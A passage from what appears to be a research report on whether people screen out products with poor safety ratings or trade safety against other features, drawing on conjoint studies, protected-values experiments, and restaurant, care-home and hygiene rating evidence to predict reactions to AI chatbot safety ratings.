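The lexicographic model predicted pairs better than the restricted weighted model for 56% of the smartphone participants and 58% of the computer participants. But the restriction also rules out some people who make trade-offs, so these figures do not show that most people refuse to make trade-offs. Without the restriction, the weighted model predicted pairs of smartphones about as well as the lexicographic model did, and predicted pairs of computers better.

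An unrestricted weighted sum can produce the same choices as a lexicographic rule, so its success does not prove that people make trade-offs. The results show that people have strong priorities, but not how many would give up their top priority for a large enough advantage elsewhere.

Other studies have found similar results. Hauser and colleagues report that in the GPS study, an unrestricted weighted model did almost as well as the best screening model, even though the researchers had chosen a setting that favoured screening. They also review a 1990 study of supermarket purchases, in which elimination by aspects did no better than a logit model. That study matters because it used real purchases rather than survey answers.

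Elimination by aspects has also performed worse than a model that combines screening with weighing. *Estimating Heterogeneous EBA and Economic Screening Rule Choice Models*, a later paper by the two researchers behind the camera study, compared the two models on data from a commercial survey. In the combined model, people removed options with certain features and then weighed all the attributes of those that remained. This model performed about as well as one with conjunctive screening. For safety ratings, this favours the idea that people who exclude some products then weigh the rest, possibly taking into account differences in safety among them.

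### When similar predictions lead to opposite advice

In the GPS study, the weighted model and the screening model led to opposite conclusions about changing a device's brand from Garmin to Magellan. Magellan had the higher average value in the weighted model, which implied that the device would gain customers, whereas the screening model implied that it would lose them.

Using the screening model, Hauser and colleagues found that only 12% of participants screened on brand, and that 82% of those preferred Garmin. About 10% of all participants insisted on Garmin and about 2% on Magellan, while brand had no effect on which devices the other 88% considered. Changing the brand to Magellan would lose the 10% as potential buyers and gain only the 2%. The screening model also predicted new answers better in this study, which gives some reason to prefer it for this decision.

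A safety rating could work similarly. If 10% of parents refuse any chatbot with a poor rating and the rest ignore the rating, a survey of average preferences would show a modest weight for safety. A developer might conclude that a small price cut would make up for a poor rating, but no price cut would persuade the parents who refuse. This example is hypothetical, since the GPS study did not test safety ratings.

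Accounting for screening can also change estimates of how much people will buy. In *Conjunctive Screening in Models of Multiple Discreteness*, Kim, Hardt and colleagues studied purchases of ice cream and frozen pizza. When they accounted for screening in the ice cream data, they estimated that fewer customers would buy a product, but that those who had not screened it out would buy more of it.

### Minimums that people state and then break

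People do not always keep to the limits they describe. Some surveys ask participants to mark "completely unacceptable" levels of an attribute, such as a price they would never pay, so that researchers can leave out any product with that level. Green, Krieger and Bansal (1988), in *Completely Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, found that participants often disregarded these answers when they later judged complete products that had an unacceptable level, though the wording of the instructions made a difference.

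One explanation is that people use "unacceptable" to mean "very bad". In *An Examination of the Use of Unacceptable Levels in Conjoint Analysis*, Mehta, Moore and Pavia (1992) tested a model that gave a low value to any feature level a person had called unacceptable, instead of removing every product that had it. With one widely used survey method, this model predicted better than strict removal but no better than a weighted model that ignored the question about unacceptable levels, so asking the question had not improved the predictions.

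The marketing researcher Joffre Swait built soft cutoffs into a choice model in 2001. Hauser and colleagues explain that Swait asked people for their cutoffs but let them choose products that violated those cutoffs. In a study of rental cars, this model fitted the choices better than models with strict consideration sets. This is weaker evidence than successful prediction of new choices would be, because Swait measured the fit on the same choices used to estimate the model.

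A simple version of a soft cutoff subtracts a penalty from a product's weighted score:

score = weighted sum − penalty × shortfall

The shortfall is how far the product falls below the cutoff. In the earlier example, chatbot C had a safety mark of 55 and a weighted score of 85.8, just ahead of B with 85.1. If a parent has a soft safety cutoff of 60 and a penalty of 1 for each missing point, C's score falls to 80.8 and the parent chooses B. If B is unavailable, the parent chooses C, because A scores only 73. If B is unavailable and the penalty is 3, C's score falls to 70.8 and the parent chooses A. Someone with a firm cutoff would also choose A, so a large penalty looks like a firm cutoff unless a product below the cutoff scores high enough to outweigh it.

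These findings suggest caution about surveys in which parents say they would never accept a high-risk chatbot. Such answers may show that a poor rating matters a lot to them, but they are weak evidence that these parents would turn down a chatbot they otherwise liked. Some newer surveys enter participants in a lottery for a product chosen according to their responses, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. Others wait until a participant has rejected a feature every time it appears, and then ask whether it is really unacceptable.

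### When people are more likely to screen

The number of options is the best-known influence on screening. In a 1976 study by the psychologist John Payne, people choosing between two apartments searched for information in a way that suggested weighing. When they had more apartments to choose from, they quickly eliminated some after looking at only a few facts. *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers* describes the same tendency in later research, most of it on consumers, and notes that people also eliminate more when each option has more attributes.

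Hauser and colleagues list several other conditions that favour simple screening rules:

- People are short of time, or are very aware of the effort a decision takes.
- They are at an early stage of the decision.
- They know the type of product well and have already worked out what they want.
- The product has prominent features that are easy to express in numbers.

Screening is less likely when there are few products or few features, when the products are really new, and when information is easy to get and there is no hurry. It is also less likely in the final choice, after people have narrowed the options.

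A model of car buying shows why the number of options should matter. Bell, Lee and Russell, in *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice*, assume that buyers choose a screening rule by comparing the effort it saves with the value of the options it removes:

value of a rule = λ × (number of options removed) − (loss of expected value)

Here λ is the effort of thinking about one more option. If all options are equally attractive, reducing their number from J to n loses ln(J/n) in expected value, because the buyer is less likely to find one that suits them particularly well. Cutting 350 cars to six removes 344 options and loses about 4.07, so it is worthwhile if λ is more than 0.012. Cutting six chatbots to three removes three options and loses 0.69, so λ would have to be more than 0.23, about twenty times as much. This threshold is lower if the user was unlikely to choose the three removed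 chatbots anyway.

Experiments do not always find that people screen more when they have more options. When Yee and colleagues gave another 86 students 16 phones instead of 32 and asked which they would consider, the lexicographic model's advantage over the restricted weighted model did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that even 16 phones may have been enough to make people simplify. In the three experiments that Wamhoff and Baumgartner analysed, estimated screening was most common for smartphones, where each question offered only three products. The experiments also differed in products and participants, so this does not show that fewer options cause more screening, but it does suggest that people can screen even when they have few options.

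### Predictions for a market with six AI assistants

If most users know about six AI assistants, most of the conditions favour weighing the options rather than eliminating them, because the list is short, the products are new, and people can usually take their time and try several assistants for free. Hauser and colleagues add that when people must trade one strength against another in a small set, the difficulty of the choice tends to make them weigh the options. Users would face this kind of choice if the safer assistants are also less capable.

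Other conditions could favor elimination. Assistants have many features, and reading a system card for each one takes considerable effort, so users could use a simple safety grade to shorten the list. Screening may also become more common as people gain experience with assistants and develop fixed requirements.

In the experiments with three to six products per question, about 70% to 80% of participants screened, but that rate may not apply to users of AI assistants. The camera participants answered at least twelve questions with six cameras in each, so they saw more than 70 descriptions and may have used cutoffs to get through them quickly. A person choosing an assistant might compare six products once. Participants also usually screened on only one or two attributes, and for cameras the most common was price. Users of AI assistants might similarly refuse to pay for a subscription while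 treating safety as one consideration among many.

An assistant with a poor safety rating would most likely lose some users, but most people would still consider it. A minority might refuse any assistant below a certain grade. The size of that minority depends on whether safety is among the one or two attributes on which people set cutoffs. The camera, phone, printer and computer experiments did not test this because none of them included a safety rating.

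Screening on safety should be more common when there are more products to choose from. A school district reviewing hundreds of educational AI products cannot compare them all closely, and neither can a parent searching an app store for a companion chatbot. Both have good reason to use a published grade to discard most products before looking at the rest.

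## Whether people refuse to trade safety for other benefits

In the camera experiments, people set cutoffs on price more often than on anything else, but none of the cameras was dangerous, and people may treat safety differently. Many say that no benefit could justify certain risks to life or health, and some are offended even to be asked. Yet people accept small risks every day, and some workers take dangerous jobs for better pay.

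### Safety counts for more in a direct choice

In 1988 Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described the prominence effect in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. People give the more important attribute more weight when choosing between two options than when working out how much of one attribute would make up for a loss of the other. One problem they posed concerned road safety in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. One programme would reduce deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of the people who chose between them took the first, which saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life.

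Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw the same programmes with one number missing, such as the cost of the safer programme, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who writes $40 million thinks $55 million is too much for the safer programme, and should therefore choose the cheaper one. When people filled in that cost, fewer than one in twenty gave an answer that favoured the safer programme.

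A survey that asks parents how much more they would pay for a safer chatbot could therefore underestimate how often they would pick the safer of two. *Paired Comparison and Contingent Valuation Approaches to Morbidity Risk Valuation* (Magat, Viscusi and Huber, 1988) found a similar gap for household chemicals. In four applications, people valued avoiding illness more when they compared pairs of products than when they stated what they would pay. The prominence effect would explain this, though other differences between the two methods might too.

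Favouring safety in this way is weaker than refusing to trade it. A third of the people choosing between road programmes took the cheaper one, and those who chose the safer one might have rejected it had it cost $500 million. The same paper reports this effect for technical knowledge in hiring engineers, so it is not specific to safety. The effect also leads people to choose the safer of two options, as a lexicographic rule would, rather than reject both.

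### Values that people say have no price

Some people say they would refuse any trade. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people will not trade for others, particularly economic ones, and proposed that these values come from moral rules about actions. For example, someone with a protected value for forests may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase would not affect any forest.

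In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) read 50 students a list of 13 controversial actions. The students said whether each action would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or never acceptable. On average, 57% of answers were "never". The figure was 80% for exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals and 88% for building a water system with lead pipes. Only dumping a factory's waste in a river drew more "never" answers, at 90%.

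Safety therefore seems more likely than most of the other concerns on the list to make people refuse a trade-off. But the students were much more tolerant of harm connected with their own shopping. Only 36% said it was never acceptable to buy clothes from a manufacturer that uses child labour, and 28% said the same of eating tuna caught by boats that kill dolphins.

The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify the actions they had refused. They thought of such benefits for about half of their refusals, but for 46% of those about steelworkers and 39% of those about lead pipes. They withdrew only about a tenth of all their refusals.

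The students could give these answers without giving up any benefit, because the question named none. Baron and Leshner write that their results do not predict behaviour. Shoppers in the studies of "completely unacceptable" features often accepted those features later.

People may also refuse because others would judge them for considering the trade. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a taboo trade-off as exchanging a sacred value, such as a life, for money or another everyday good, and a tragic trade-off as choosing between two sacred values. The researchers asked 228 people to judge a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a five-year-old's liver transplant or on equipment and salaries. In another version, the director had one liver for two sick boys.

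Participants' outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.41 when the director spent the money on the hospital and 2.45 when he saved the child. Even when he saved the child, participants were more outraged if he deliberated for a long time (3.43) than if he decided quickly (1.51). In the version with two boys, long deliberation made people less outraged.

A parent might similarly expect disapproval for weighing a child's safety against a subscription fee, and so have a reason to say they would never do it. However, the experiment measured reactions to someone else's decision, and a child's life was directly at stake in that decision, whereas a chatbot rating usually describes a risk.

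What counts as taboo also varies. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, buying and selling things such as votes or human organs outraged conservative, liberal and socialist students but hardly bothered libertarians. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. A parent who would not risk a child's safety to save $20 a month might accept some risk to help a child who is failing at school.

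### Avoiding a painful comparison

Some trade-offs are unpleasant to think about, even in private. *Emotional Trade-Off Difficulty and Choice* (Luce, Payne and Bettman, 1999) reports three experiments in which people were more likely to choose higher quality over a lower price when the quality in question was more emotionally charged. They were also more likely to choose higher quality when the choice involved losing quality rather than gaining it. Both effects remained after the researchers accounted for how important each person considered quality and price, so safety could influence a choice more than its stated importance would suggest.

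People can also avoid the comparison by keeping what they have. Luce's *Decision Making as Coping* describes an experiment in which participants imagined choosing one of four cars. Some participants saw descriptions that included routine handling and sound quality, while others saw descriptions that included the occupants' chances of surviving an accident and the pollution the car caused. Earlier participants had rated the two sets as similarly important, but survival and pollution were more upsetting to trade away.

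Some participants also imagined that they had already tentatively chosen one of the cars and could switch without penalty. When the descriptions covered handling and sound, 55% kept that car, while 43% of people without an earlier choice chose it. When the descriptions covered survival and pollution, 87% kept it, while 43% of people without an earlier choice chose it. People who could keep an earlier choice also expected to feel less upset by the survival decision.

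Luce argues that people cope with painful choices by avoiding explicit trade-offs. A cancer patient might look only at survival rates, keep an earlier choice, or follow a doctor's recommendation without comparing the treatments. Looking only at survival favours the safest option, but the other two strategies can favour any option. A strong emotional reaction to a safety rating is therefore not enough to predict that people will reject the product.

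### What people accept in return for risk

Economists have long studied how much people pay, or give up in wages, to reduce risks. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, gives estimates for a sample of workers in Oregon. Their extra pay for riskier work implied that they valued avoiding an injury at $48,000 on average, which is equivalent to $4.80 for each additional 1-in-10,000 chance of injury. The value per injury was $26,000 for smokers and $83,000 for non-smokers who wore seat belts, so even the more cautious group accepted some risk for money.

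Wage data can fail to identify people who would not do dangerous work at any wage. They take safer jobs, but so do people who would have done dangerous work for slightly more money. The estimates show that many people trade safety for pay, but not that everyone does.

Governments use similar figures to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, reducing each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $142 per person, because 100,000 such reductions prevent one death on average. The figure does not measure what a person would accept in return for certain death. People can pay a limited amount to avoid a small risk and still refuse any sum for their own life or their child's.

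The US Consumer Product Safety Commission also put a higher but still finite value on children's lives. In 2024 it decided to value the life of a person under 18 at twice that of an adult, but it withdrew the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. This shows how an agency made trade-offs and isn't evidence of how parents choose.

The evidence closest to a choice between consumer products comes from *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987), which estimated how more than 1,500 consumers traded money against the risks of using an insecticide and a toilet bowl cleaner. The consumers valued lower risk, but each further reduction was worth less to them. They were willing to pay a premium to eliminate one risk completely, and they gave much more weight to increases in risk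 than to decreases.

These consumers put a price on safety, but the price per unit of risk varied. If AI users respond similarly, a developer could lose more customers when its safety rating falls than it gains when the rating rises. Labelling a particular danger as eliminated could also attract far more people than labelling it as halved.

### Refusal weakens as the risk falls

A value that is beyond trade should not depend on probability. If a harm is infinitely bad, any chance of it is infinitely bad too, because p × ∞ = ∞ for every p above zero. Baron and Leshner tested this by asking 49 people to imagine that they were US regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. For each combination of harm and benefit, participants rated how willing they were to approve the wheat at different probabilities of each, and then said which general statements they agreed with.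 The researchers counted a value as protected if a participant agreed, for example, that the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm.

The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
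| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Protected values made a large difference at every level of risk, but some people who held them still approved the wheat when harm was very unlikely. At the lowest risk, approval among people with a protected value fell from 43% to 13% when the chance of the benefit fell from 100% to 10%.

The kinds of harm and benefit affected how often people expressed a protected value. They did so in 11% of cases when one in a million people who ate the wheat would get a stomach ache, and in 29% when one in a million would die. They did so in 30% of cases when the benefit was cheaper wheat and higher profits for farmers in the United States, and in 19% when it was halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries.

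People may have treated a 1-in-10,000,000 chance as zero, so in another experiment Baron and Leshner varied the number of harms as well as their probability. They used ten issues, such as the extinction of a species and the refusal of cancer surgery to someone who could not pay. The number of harms affected answers about protected values too, and this effect was not significantly different from the effect on other values.

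The order of the questions also mattered. People with protected values who judged specific cases first accepted 36% of them, while those who first answered general questions about what should be allowed accepted 18%. A survey that begins by asking parents whether they would ever accept an unsafe chatbot might therefore get stricter answers about particular products.

These results show that many people who say they would accept no harm will accept some risk of it. They do not prove that each person weighed risk against benefit, since people with different cutoffs could produce the same averages.

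### Which AI ratings are most likely to exclude a product

None of these experiments involved an AI product, so any prediction about AI ratings is an inference. People seem most likely to refuse to trade away safety when a rating describes a serious harm to someone they are responsible for. A parent might rule out a chatbot at any price after reading that it gave self-harm instructions to a tester posing as a fourteen-year-old. An office worker who reads that an AI company got a C for its preparations against catastrophic risks is more likely to treat the grade as one consideration among several.

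The evidence that the severity of the harm affects refusals is fairly direct, since people refused more often over deaths than over stomach aches. The evidence that responsibility affects them is weaker. Fiske and Tetlock write in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it morally offensive to be asked what their children are worth in money, but the wheat and hospital experiments did not compare people's own children with strangers.

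People do not always care less about distant harm. In the wheat experiment, participants expressed protected values slightly more often over the extinction of several wild species (33%) than over human deaths (29%). Because protected values concern taking part in something wrong, a few users might also boycott an AI company over catastrophic risk even if they knew their subscription made no difference.

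The way a rating describes risk could also affect whether people refuse a product. "Unacceptable risk" gives no probability, so parents may imagine that the harm is likely. A system card that reports a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 test conversations makes the risk look small. The wheat results suggest that fewer people would refuse a product if its developer published a figure like this, even if the figure described the same behaviour as the label.

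A severe rating may also do more to stop parents from choosing a new chatbot than to make them remove one their child already uses. Luce's participants usually kept the car they had tentatively chosen when the alternatives forced them to think about survival. Baron and Leshner note that protected values apply more to actions than to omissions. Installing a chatbot is an action, but parents who leave one in place may not feel they have chosen anything.

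## How people use safety ratings of food, cars, care homes and connected devices

The experiments on protected values used hypothetical decisions, and none included a published safety rating. Restaurants, care homes, cars, packaged food and connected devices have carried ratings for years. Some of the evidence about those ratings comes from what people bought, but none of it concerns AI products.

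The most useful evidence is how demand changes from one rating level to the next. Demand should fall sharply at one level if many people share a cutoff, and more evenly if people weigh the rating against other features or have different cutoffs. If demand doesn't change at all, people may not know the rating, care about it, or have a better option. A sharp fall doesn't prove that people use a cutoff, because they may believe that the product gets much worse at that level.

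### The hygiene ratings that people in the UK say they accept

England, Wales and Northern Ireland have shared a Food Hygiene Rating Scheme since 2010. Local officials inspect restaurants, takeaways, shops and other food businesses and rate them from 0 to 5. The Food Standards Agency, the government department that runs the scheme with local authorities, regularly surveys the public about it. Shillitoe, Murray and colleagues (2026) report on a survey of 4,804 adults, carried out from October 2024 to February 2025, in *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme (FHRS)*. Respondents who had heard of the scheme said whether they would still eat at a restaurant or takeaway if they saw each of these ratings on its sticker.

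| Rating | Official description | Would still eat there | Would not | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Good | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | Generally satisfactory | 60% | 30% | 11% |
| 2 | Improvement necessary | 10% | 82% | 8% |
| 1 | Major improvement necessary | 2% | 94% | 3% |
| 0 | Urgent improvement necessary | 2% | 95% | 3% |

Almost everyone says they would refuse a 1 or a 0. Acceptance falls most between 3 and 2, by 50 percentage points, where the description changes from "satisfactory" to "improvement necessary". People may therefore base their cutoff on the wording, as they might with "Unacceptable Risk" for a chatbot, but the survey did not test the numbers and the descriptions separately.

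A model in which people weigh hygiene against other things can produce a pattern similar to these answers, so they are weaker evidence for cutoffs than they seem. In a logit model, each loss of attractiveness lowers the log-odds of acceptance, the natural logarithm of the ratio of people who accept to people who refuse. Excluding people who did not know, the log-odds are 3.1 for a rating of 4, 0.7 for a 3 and −2.1 for a 2. They fall by nearly equal amounts, 2.5 from 4 to 3 and 2.8 from 3 to 2. The percentages drop most in the middle of the scale partly because they have little room to move near 0% and 100%.

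The survey did not ask whether people would accept a rating of 2 in return for a cheaper or better meal, and only an offer of that kind could separate the two explanations. Refusing is also easy in this market, since a diner can usually eat somewhere else or go home.

### Minimums that rise and bend

The agency also asks people for the lowest rating they would usually consider acceptable. *Food and You 2 Annual Report* (Shillitoe, Clifford and Jenkins, 2026) reports the answers from the next survey, Wave 11, which ran from May to August 2025. Among people who had heard of the scheme, 52% named 4 and 14% named 5, so about two-thirds would accept only a 4 or better. A quarter named 3, and about 4% named a lower rating.

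People have become stricter since the winter of 2021–22, when 49% named 4 or 5 and 40% named 3. Most of the change came between the last two surveys, when the share naming 4 or 5 rose from 53% to 66% within months. At the same time, the agency switched from two surveys a year to one and moved to a fixed set of questions, which may explain some of the jump.

People also make exceptions to these minimums. In the 2024–25 survey, 53% named 4 or 5 as their lowest acceptable rating, but only 30% said they would refuse to eat at a place rated 3. Another 60% would eat there, although only 42% had named a minimum of 3 or lower. Even if all of the 5% who named no number were among that 60%, at least 13% of people named a minimum of 4 or 5 but would still eat at a 3. That is about a quarter of those who set such a minimum.

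These people treat their minimum as a soft cutoff, possibly because the two questions described different situations. The question about minimums asked what rating people would usually accept when thinking of buying food, while the other asked whether they would still eat at a place after seeing its rating on arrival. Leaving at that point takes some effort and means giving up a plan. A user who learns of a poor safety rating after installing a chatbot is in a similar position.

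Minimums also depend on the occasion. Among people whose usual minimum was 4 or lower, 64% could think of an occasion when they would insist on a higher rating, and 24% could not. Those who could think of one chose from a list, and they could pick several answers:

| Occasion for a higher minimum | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| A special occasion | 54% |
| Being with particular people or family members | 44% |
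| Illness, pregnancy or another health issue | 40% |
| Being in an unfamiliar place | 39% |
| Being with young children | 37% |
| Being with older people | 37% |
| Wanting to go somewhere expensive | 24% |

Several of these answers fit the idea that people are stricter when someone vulnerable is at risk. But the most common answer was a special occasion, such as a birthday, which doesn't increase anyone's risk of food poisoning. People may want to avoid spoiling the day, or may take a high rating as a sign that the restaurant is better in general. For AI products, the answers suggest that the same person could accept a chatbot for their own use and refuse it for a child, but the survey did not compare the two cases for any product.

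### When the rating is missing

A new business may not have a rating yet. In England and Northern Ireland, its sticker shows that it is awaiting inspection. In the 2024–25 survey, 37% of respondents there said they would still eat at such a business, 38% said they would not, and 25% did not know. In Wales, where the wording is "rating awaited", 41% said they would and 36% said they would not.

People therefore treat an unrated business as worse than one rated 3 but much better than one rated 2. They do not seem to apply their usual minimum strictly, since an unrated business has not shown that it meets any minimum, but they do not ignore the missing rating either. The large share who did not know suggests that many people have a rule for bad ratings but none for missing ones.

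A missing sticker is more suspicious because it comes with no explanation. Of those asked, 58% said they would be less likely to eat at a business with no sticker at its entrance, and 29% said it would make no difference. About half (49%) would worry that the business was hiding a poor rating, and another 24% said they would not notice that the sticker was missing.

Some AI developers have no published safety rating. Many users will not notice that it is missing, and it is not obvious which of these cases the others would compare it to. If they think the rater has not reached the product yet, the split over new restaurants is the better guide to how they will react. If they think the developer is withholding something, they may react more strongly.

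### How often people use their minimums

About 95% of the people who knew the hygiene scheme could name a minimum rating, but far fewer usually apply one. Among people who eat out, 41% said they generally consider the hygiene rating when choosing a place, fewer than consider the quality of the food (81%), their previous experience of the place (77%) or the price (70%). Among people who order takeaways, 35% said they consider the rating.

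Checking ratings is also less common than having a minimum acceptable rating, and a minimum has no effect on a purchase if the buyer never looks at the rating. In the 2024–25 survey, 44% of respondents had checked a hygiene rating in the past year, including 52% of those living with children under 16. The overall figure rose to 55% in the 2025 survey.

All of these figures are self-reported, and Shillitoe and colleagues note that the survey cannot measure actual behaviour. A person who says they would refuse to eat at a place rated 2 may eat at one without knowing its rating, or may know the rating and go in anyway because friends are already seated.

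### What restaurant grades did to spending in Los Angeles

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter-grade cards based on its existing hygiene inspections. A score of 90 or more earned an A, a score in the 80s a B and a score in the 70s a C. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card immediately, while others did so later. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie used these differences in timing and sales tax records for 13,544 restaurants to estimate how the cards changed revenue.

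Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once display was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and by 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. The gap between A and B is about five percentage points, while the gap between B and C is less than two points and well within the margin of error, so the clearest difference is between an A and any lower grade.

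Some customers may have ruled out restaurants graded below A. If that explains the whole fall in revenue at B restaurants, these customers accounted for only about 5% of spending at a typical restaurant. Revenue would fall by the same amount if every customer visited B restaurants slightly less often, or if those restaurants cut their prices, so we can't tell from revenue figures which of these happened.

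A C grade had only a small effect on revenue, so most customers cannot have refused to eat at C restaurants. In the UK survey, 82% said they would refuse a restaurant rated 2. The two grades are not equivalent, because a C, unlike a 2, does not mean that improvement is necessary. Even so, the contrast suggests that fewer people will abandon a poorly rated product than say they would.

The effects were weaker where display was optional. Restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, and the differences between grades were not statistically significant. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers took a missing card to mean that the restaurant had not been inspected since the scheme began, so restaurants with a B could avoid the penalty by not displaying the card.

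The cards also changed the scores. Before 1998 scores were spread smoothly, but afterwards many restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think the more likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a small fault when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. Restaurants could also have improved just enough to get an A, since a 90 and a 99 earned the same card. Either way, the shared threshold made the grade less informative for restaurants near it. Some improvements were real, however, because points lost for building faults such as poor ventilation, which are hard for inspectors to ignore, fell by 19%.

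Later work has weakened Jin and Leslie's best-known result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that Southern California had a very large salmonella outbreak in the years before Los Angeles introduced grade cards, and that illness then fell across the region. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found the same benefit. In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but reported that the fall in Los Angeles was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California.

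Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue results or offer evidence against them. The Los Angeles study is therefore still useful evidence about demand, though it is no longer good evidence that the cards made people healthier.

### Scores out of 100 in San Francisco

San Francisco publishes restaurant hygiene scores from 0 to 100. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with the city and the review site Yelp to study the effect of showing these scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. According to a conference version of the paper, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those for higher-scoring restaurants. The researchers then added an alert for only the lowest-scoring restaurants, and intentions fell by a further 9%.

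If the second fall applies to what remained after the first, low-scoring restaurants kept about 80% of the interest they would otherwise have had. Most Yelp users either missed the warning or did not treat it as a reason to exclude the restaurant. The study compared only two groups of restaurants, so it does not show whether interest fell suddenly at one score or gradually across the scale.

In *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, Kim and Martin (2021) asked 1,149 Californians what they would pay for a meal at the restaurant they visited most if its score fell in each of six ranges spanning the whole scale. Participants also guessed how many restaurants in each range had a high-risk violation, and could earn a bonus for good guesses. The table shows the average answers of the 379 people who received no extra information, alongside the actual rate of violations.

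| Score | Would pay | Guessed share with a high-risk violation | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | $25.54 | 13% | 0% |
| 91–95 | $23.76 | 14% | 18% |
| 86–90 | $20.50 | 18% | 27% |
| 81–85 | $18.30 | 22% | 76% |
| 76–80 | $15.44 | 27% | 80% |
| 71–75 | $13.22 | 33% | 91% |

The amount people would pay falls by $1.78 to $3.26 at each step, with no sudden drop, as expected if people weigh risk. But the participants did not know that the actual risk jumps from 27% to 76% between the third and fourth ranges. Some of them might have had a firm cutoff there if they had known.

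The averages may also hide refusals. When the score fell from the top range to the bottom one, the average payment roughly halved. This could happen if everyone would pay half as much, or if half the participants would pay nothing and the rest would pay the same as before. The answers became more spread out relative to their average, as one would expect if some people dropped to a very low price while others barely changed theirs, but this does not show how many refused.

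Two other groups first saw a table that grouped the scores into the city's own bands, one of which ended at 85. One of these groups also read what each band meant. Both groups lowered their price by about $3.40 on average between scores of 86–90 and 81–85, compared with $2.20 among people who had not seen the bands. The difference is only about a dollar and could be partly chance. If it is real, dividing a score into bands makes people react more strongly at the boundaries.

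An AI product's benchmark score is more like a San Francisco hygiene score than a British hygiene sticker. A chatbot that scores 83 out of 100 for safety may be far more dangerous than one that scores 88, but a user couldn't tell that from the scores.

### Care homes and the effect of one more star

People often choose a care home for a relative. The US government publishes reports on nursing home quality, which in the early years consisted of many separate measures. As Ho and colleagues note, a 2012 study by Rachel Werner and others found that these reports led patients towards better homes, but that the effect was "minimal".

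In December 2008 the government added an overall rating of one to five stars. A 2016 study by Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky found a clearer response to the stars. One-star homes typically lost about 8% of their market share, and five-star homes gained about 6%. One-star homes still kept most of their share, so most families either did not rule out a home for having one star or were unable to.

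Marcelo Perraillon and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of a single star on a care home's rating. The government calculates stars from underlying scores, so two homes with almost the same score can get different ratings if a cutoff falls between them. Their care should be nearly the same, so any difference in new admissions should come from the star. Homes that gained a star attracted more new residents, but Kim and Martin note that the study found no such effect at the low end of the scale.

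If many families had refused one-star homes but accepted two-star ones, admissions should have jumped at that boundary. Perraillon and colleagues suggest that areas with poor ratings may have too few places in better homes, so families have to take whatever is available. A person leaving hospital who cannot live alone has no real alternative to entering a home.

A stricter cutoff could produce the same result. If families refuse every home below three stars, rising from one star to two does not help a home attract residents. Researchers could test this explanation against a shortage of places by looking only at areas where better homes have empty beds. In those areas, one-star and two-star homes should both lose residents if families use a three-star cutoff, but the difference between one and two stars should start to affect families' choices if the cause is a shortage.

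People also appear to respond to a provider's rank among its rivals. Kim and Martin cite a 2009 study by Devin Pope which found that a hospital's rank in a magazine list affected its number of patients even after accounting for its score. They also cite a study of US colleges in which rising by one place increased applications by about 1%. Someone with a fixed minimum score would not care about rank, so these results fit people who compare the options with one another.

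The response to ratings may come from a small group of people. In a 2006 study of health insurance plans, which Kim and Martin also cite, published ratings affected the choices of only a small fraction of people, but those people gained a lot from them. This resembles the earlier example in which a few parents refuse poorly rated chatbots and the rest ignore the rating.

Families who apply a cutoff to an overall rating also accept the rater's priorities. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star*, ranked 10,676 US care homes by the official stars and by a measure built on consumers' own values. Only about half the homes had similar rankings on both. A family that rejects every home below four stars could therefore reject one that does well on what matters most to them.

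The stars may not measure quality well either. *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care*, published in January 2026, calls them an unreliable performance measure, because homes with different stars are hard to tell apart once the underlying measures are considered. *Web-Based Public Reporting as a Decision-Making Tool for Consumers of Long-Term Care*, an analysis of care-home websites in the US and the UK, found that users have no way to judge how trustworthy the information is. People may use online reviews instead. Kim and Martin report that Yelp ratings had a larger effect on nursing-home admissions than official ratings did.

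### Crash tests, food labels and connected devices

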